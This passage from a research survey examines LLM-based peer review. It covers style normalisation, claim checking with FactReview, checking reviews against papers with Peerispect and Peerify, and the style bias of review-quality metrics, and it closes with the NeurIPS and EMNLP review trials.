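A search found no trial in which researchers normalised full papers before an LLM reviewed them. The nearest precedent is an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It compared research proposals by people with proposals by a language model on seven topics, with 49 proposals in each group and 104 researchers taking part. The experimenters put the proposals into one style, and people then rated them without knowing their origin. The model's proposals scored higher for novelty, and feasibility did not differ significantly. Because the experiment didn't compare original with normalised text, it can't show how much the common style mattered. A proposal is also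 much easier to restate than a paper, because it has no results.

The tone study came close to testing style removal when the researchers deleted boosters from the confident papers, as a normaliser would. This lowered scores significantly only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deleting hedges from the hedged papers would have been more useful, since the penalty for hedging was larger than any reward for confidence, but the researchers did not score papers edited that way.

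The most obvious risk is losing content. The rewrites in that study left most sentences untouched, but the native-like versions still scored 0.963 for factual consistency with the originals and the non-native-like ones 0.982. A normaliser that restated every sentence would have many more chances to change a claim. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 test in which models wrote 150 passages about supplied papers. People found the passages readable but rated their consistency with the sources below 3 out of 5 on average. Current models are probably better at staying consistent with their sources.

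Claim lists can also be incomplete. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims and checks them. The study's 60 fully annotated papers contain 7,300 claims, about 120 each, so missing even 2% would leave out two or three claims from a typical paper. In a trial on 36 of these papers, the system found 88.1% of the claims in a combined list, while graduate students working alone found 68.3%. The combined list came only from the students and the system, so neither figure accounts for claims that both missed.

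Hedges are hard to normalise because a "may" can be either a habit of style or a real doubt. In *PEERISPECT*, Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that turns reviewers' comments into short claims and removes the hedges. "The baselines may be too weak" would presumably become "the baselines are too weak", which is easier to refute. If a normaliser did this to papers, a careful author's claims would look as sweeping as everyone else's and might fail a check that the original wording would have passed. A safer rule would drop the hedge but record the limits behind it, such as the number of models tested.

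A paper's framing can survive a normaliser because it also depends on which claims the paper makes. Suppose a method helps on two benchmarks and has no effect on three others, but the paper mentions those three only in an appendix. A normaliser that restates the main text will list the two successes in neutral words and omit the other three results. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the framing of evidence mattered more than most other features they varied, so a normaliser that changes only the wording may leave the larger effect in place.

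The model that normalises papers' style before review may also have the same stylistic biases as the reviewer, since both are language models. This does little harm if it raises every paper's score by the same amount, although the acceptance threshold would then have to change. Generated papers could still benefit, because the model may preserve their claims more completely when the text already resembles its own, while distorting unusual arguments written by people.

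A normaliser could remove a planted flaw. If the abstract reports a speed-up of 2.5 times and the table shows 1.1, a model asked for a clean summary may keep one figure and drop the other, and the reviewer would never see the contradiction. Researchers could test the normaliser without running a reviewer. After normalising, the confident and hedged versions of a paper should be nearly identical, while the sound and flawed versions should still differ at the flaw.

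### Checking a paper's claims against its evidence

A claim-checking system matches each claim to the table, figure, proof or code said to support it, and the paper is then judged on those matches. FactReview is the most thorough trial of this approach so far.

The system first extracts the claims. Separate agents, which are models that can use tools, then search for earlier work that undercuts a novelty claim, redo derivations, compare the code with the paper's description and check whether each conclusion rests on a suitable experiment. For some claims, another agent runs the authors' code. It can fix paths and software versions but not the experiment itself. The system then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned (the authors might be able to explain the problem) or unverified.

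In the standard setting, a claim counts as supported only if at least two-thirds of the applicable checks find sufficient evidence for it, so a claim with four such checks needs three. A model judges the evidence in each check, but an ordinary program applies the rule.

Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers, 52 of them written by AI. Human annotators had labelled the papers' claims. The researchers compared the system with a single model call, two reviewing systems and two general-purpose coding agents that received the same instructions.

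| System | Flawed or questioned claims marked as supported | Flawed or questioned claims caught | Sound claims marked as supported | Claims with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 29.6% | 43.7% | 76.8% | 56.9% |
| DeepReviewer 2.0 | 23.4% | 57.8% | 73.5% | 63.2% |
| ReviewGrounder | 20.7% | 61.3% | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 68.9% | 80.4% | 71.5% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 70.6% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
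| FactReview | 6.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

FactReview marked bad claims as supported less than half as often as Codex did, a difference of 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 9.9). It also marked slightly fewer sound claims as supported, so some of the gain might come from strictness. But when a claim needed only one successful check, FactReview marked 84.7% of sound claims and 10.4% of bad ones as supported, better than Codex on both.

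When the researchers gave a model the same evidence and rules and let it choose the label, instead of having a program apply the rules, the share of bad claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. This suggests that a model's final verdict can be too generous even when its evidence is good, which would also explain why some model reviewers list serious problems and then recommend acceptance.

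Only 28 of the papers had usable repositories for this test. Running their code lowered the share of bad claims marked as supported by less than one might expect, from 8.0% to 6.5%. At least one experiment ran to completion for 14 of the papers, and a run provided valid evidence about a claim for only eight. The most common obstacle was missing data or model weights.

Running a paper's code can still expose problems that reading the paper would not. One paper described a system that generates 3D city scenes from text instructions. FactReview ran the code with "university campus" and then with "industrial district" and found that the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene. The single model call had marked the claim that text controls the scene as supported. The same paper credited most of its image quality to one component, although its own results showed that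 removing a different component did more than three times as much damage. Comparing the claim with a table was enough to catch this.

These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, because annotators started from claims that FactReview's own preparation software had proposed, although they corrected the list and added missing claims. Labelling claims also requires judgement. Two annotators agreed fairly well (0.757, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but students and FactReview gave the same label to only 61.5% of the claims they had both found.

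In a separate trial, students found 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes with FactReview's report, 7.1 in 34 minutes with a report from Codex, and 5.6 in 96 minutes alone. People who finish in a quarter of the time have probably read less of the paper, so problems missing from the report may get less attention. The model calls cost $3.20 per paper, which would be about $74,000 for the papers AAAI reviewed for its 2026 conference.

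FactReview can mark a bad claim as flawed, which is close to reacting to a planted flaw, but it gives no score and leaves the decision to people. Its results come from one version of each paper, so they do not show how much the labels change with the wording. Claim checking might reverse the usual effect of tone, because a sweeping claim needs more evidence than a modest one.

Turning the labels into a score would create problems. If soundness were the share of claims that hold up, a paper with three sound core claims and one flawed one would get 75%. The authors could split the sound claims into twelve smaller ones and get 92% without changing the research. Failing any paper with an unsupported core claim would prevent this but would also fail many good papers. FactReview marked 77.6% of sound claims as supported, so a paper with five sound core claims would have all five marked as supported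 only about 28% of the time, if the errors were independent. A workable rule would have to separate claims the system found to be wrong from claims it could not check.

### Checking the review against the paper

Two related systems check statements in the review instead of those in the paper. Ghorbanpour and colleagues' tool, Peerispect, extracts factual claims from a review, finds the passages in the paper closest to each one and has a model decide whether they support it. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, uses a similar process with more models and a larger set of claims. Both are meant to catch false statements in reviews, such as that a paper has no ablation study when it has one.

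Both systems did well on claims taken from the papers, which are supported by definition. Peerispect labelled up to 90.5% of 500 such claims correctly, but only 28.7% of 150 claims from real reviews. The table shows the best result for each set of claims in the Peerify study, and how often a system would be right if it gave every claim the most common label.

| Source of the claims and labels | Claims | Best accuracy | Always choosing the most common label |
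|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the paper | 500 | 90.4% | 100% |
| Claims from reviews, labelled from the authors' replies | 800 | 32.4% | 38.8% |
| Claims from reviews, labelled from the paper | 800 | 51.4% | 44.9% |
| Claims from reviews, labelled by people | 300 | 34.0% | 35.7% |

These figures are for models that saw only retrieved passages. Given the whole paper, no model got more than 38% of the human-labelled claims right. For most of these sets, a system that never read the paper would have done about as well.

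The labels are part of the problem. For the 800 review claims, the researchers derived one set of labels from the authors' replies and another from the manuscript. The two sets agreed on 175 claims (22%), compared with about 20% expected by chance. Authors dispute criticisms for many reasons, and some criticisms concern things a paper leaves out. The human labels matched the reply-based labels 90.3% of the time, so they appear to reflect the discussion more than the manuscript, and a model given only the paper cannot be expected to reproduce them.

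The easy set is also a poor guide because a system that marked every claim as supported would get a perfect score on it, just as a reviewer that gives every paper a 5 would pass a test of sensitivity to presentation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly labelled up to 87% of the claims in the easy set but at most 23% of the review claims whose labels were based on the paper.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also inspected 150 errors on claims taken directly from papers. In 83 cases, the model had the right passage but did not label the claim as supported because the passage lacked some detail, such as an exact count. In another 54, the search did not retrieve the right passage. Claim checkers for papers would face both problems, since the evidence for one claim is often spread across a table, its caption and an appendix.

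Even a perfect tool for checking reviews against the paper would not make them less dependent on how the paper describes itself. If the abstract calls a method robust and the review repeats it, the tool will mark the review's statement as supported. A review that copied the abstract would do better on this check than one with original criticisms. The check can catch misreadings, but catching an unsupported claim in the paper would require comparing the claim with the paper's own evidence.

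### Scoring clarity apart from soundness

Many review forms score clarity separately so that a reviewer can reward good writing without raising the scores for the science. In the tone study, this seemed to work for fluency but not for a confident tone, which also raised the scores for soundness and evidence. The model had read the same confident prose before it gave any scores, and nothing on the form kept one judgement from influencing another.

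A stricter separation would use one model call to read the full paper and score only its clarity, and another to read only the claim list and score soundness. A fixed formula would then combine the scores, as FactReview's program does with its labels. If clarity counted for a tenth of the total, one more point on a four-point clarity scale would add a quarter of a point on a ten-point overall scale, and polish could add at most three-quarters of a point.

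A little evidence suggests that asking for separate scores changes how a model weighs information. When Li, Li and colleagues reversed the verdict in one review, GPT-4o's final score fell sharply if the prompt asked only for a score, but barely moved if it asked for a score on each aspect. The model also failed to react to damaged papers, so its score may have been stable only because the model was insensitive to its input. Each score would also need its own validation. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey that evidence of an evaluator's accuracy on one property does not carry over to others, so agreement with experts on soundness is little evidence that the same model's significance scores can be trusted.

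### Metrics that reward polished reviews

Developers of reviewing systems often have another model grade the reviews, which can bring back the same sensitivity to style. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tests 29 such metrics from four earlier works, all meant to measure substance, such as depth of analysis or constructiveness. The researchers took 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and had language models rewrite each six times, changing the wording but keeping the judgements. Graduate students checked 50 pairs, and in 94% of their ratings the two versions gave authors essentially the same feedback. GPT-5-mini then scored both versions on every metric.

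Twenty-three metrics gave significantly different scores to the rewritten reviews. Only seven passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows examples.

| Metric | Scale | Average change after rewriting | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0 to 100 | +5.57 | +1.08 |
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0 to 5 | +0.38 | +0.93 |
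| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0 to 1 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
| Number of insights (ReviewEval) | No upper limit | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1 to 10 | −1.19 | −1.52 |

The p-values overstate the certainty because the six rewrites of one review are not independent, but shifts of a full standard deviation are hard to dismiss. The ScholarPeer metrics, which compare each review with a human-written one, fell after rewriting. The researchers suggest that rewriting may make a review look less like the human-written one. Some of the increases in the other metrics may be deserved, since a clearer review can be more constructive.

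The stable metrics mostly measured specific things, such as how many insights a review contains or how much of it discusses methods. Broad judgements of quality changed most. Even the stable metrics need care, because the result changed for four of the seven when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

Automated survey articles show a similar gap between general ratings and concrete checks. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark that rated the content of such articles and tested whether a model could answer quiz questions from them. One system scored 4.42 out of 5 for content and 1.97 out of 10 on the topic-specific quiz, while a rival scored 4.20 and 3.19, so the articles with the higher content rating were less informative.

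A metric is especially hard to interpret when the tool that recommended a change also measures the result. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an assistant that comments on reviewers' drafts. In 120 reviews it flagged 209 comments, and after reviewers edited their drafts, the tool's own scores went up. The organisers say a wider evaluation is needed and plan to look at how often authors complain about their reviews. One of the tool's checks is useful here because it flags reviewers who treat a disclosed limitation as a weakness. But the tool has access only to the review text, so it cannot check whether a criticism is true.

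The two-part test avoids much of this difficulty because it compares the scores a reviewer gives to papers, so nobody has to grade the prose of the reviews.

### The NeurIPS and EMNLP experiments

Baumann and colleagues cite two 2026 conference trials as examples of proper evaluation. The NeurIPS trial compares unassisted reviews with reviews written with two kinds of AI help, and area chairs judge them blind. It randomly assigns a condition to each paper a reviewer handles, so the same person can work under different conditions. This removes much of the effect of differences between careful and careless reviewers. Reviewers and authors must both consent, and the organisers log every exchange with the model.

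If AI help mainly makes reviews more fluent, area chairs may rate them higher for that reason, as the automated metrics did, even without knowing which reviews had AI help. The organisers could use the logs to check whether a criticism came from the reviewer or from the model. They could also compare the scores that papers received under each condition to see whether AI help pushes ratings towards the middle.

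EMNLP's experiment tests reviews written entirely by AI. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes an anonymous, voluntary survey to compare the reviews' usefulness and factual accuracy. Authors choose whether to take part, according to the call for papers in LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*. Authors know their own papers best, but they also have a stake in the reviews they are rating. In the Peerify data, labels based on authors' replies agreed with labels based on the manuscript only slightly more often than chance, so authors' ratings of accuracy would be more convincing alongside an independent check.

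Searches in early October 2026 found no published results from either experiment.
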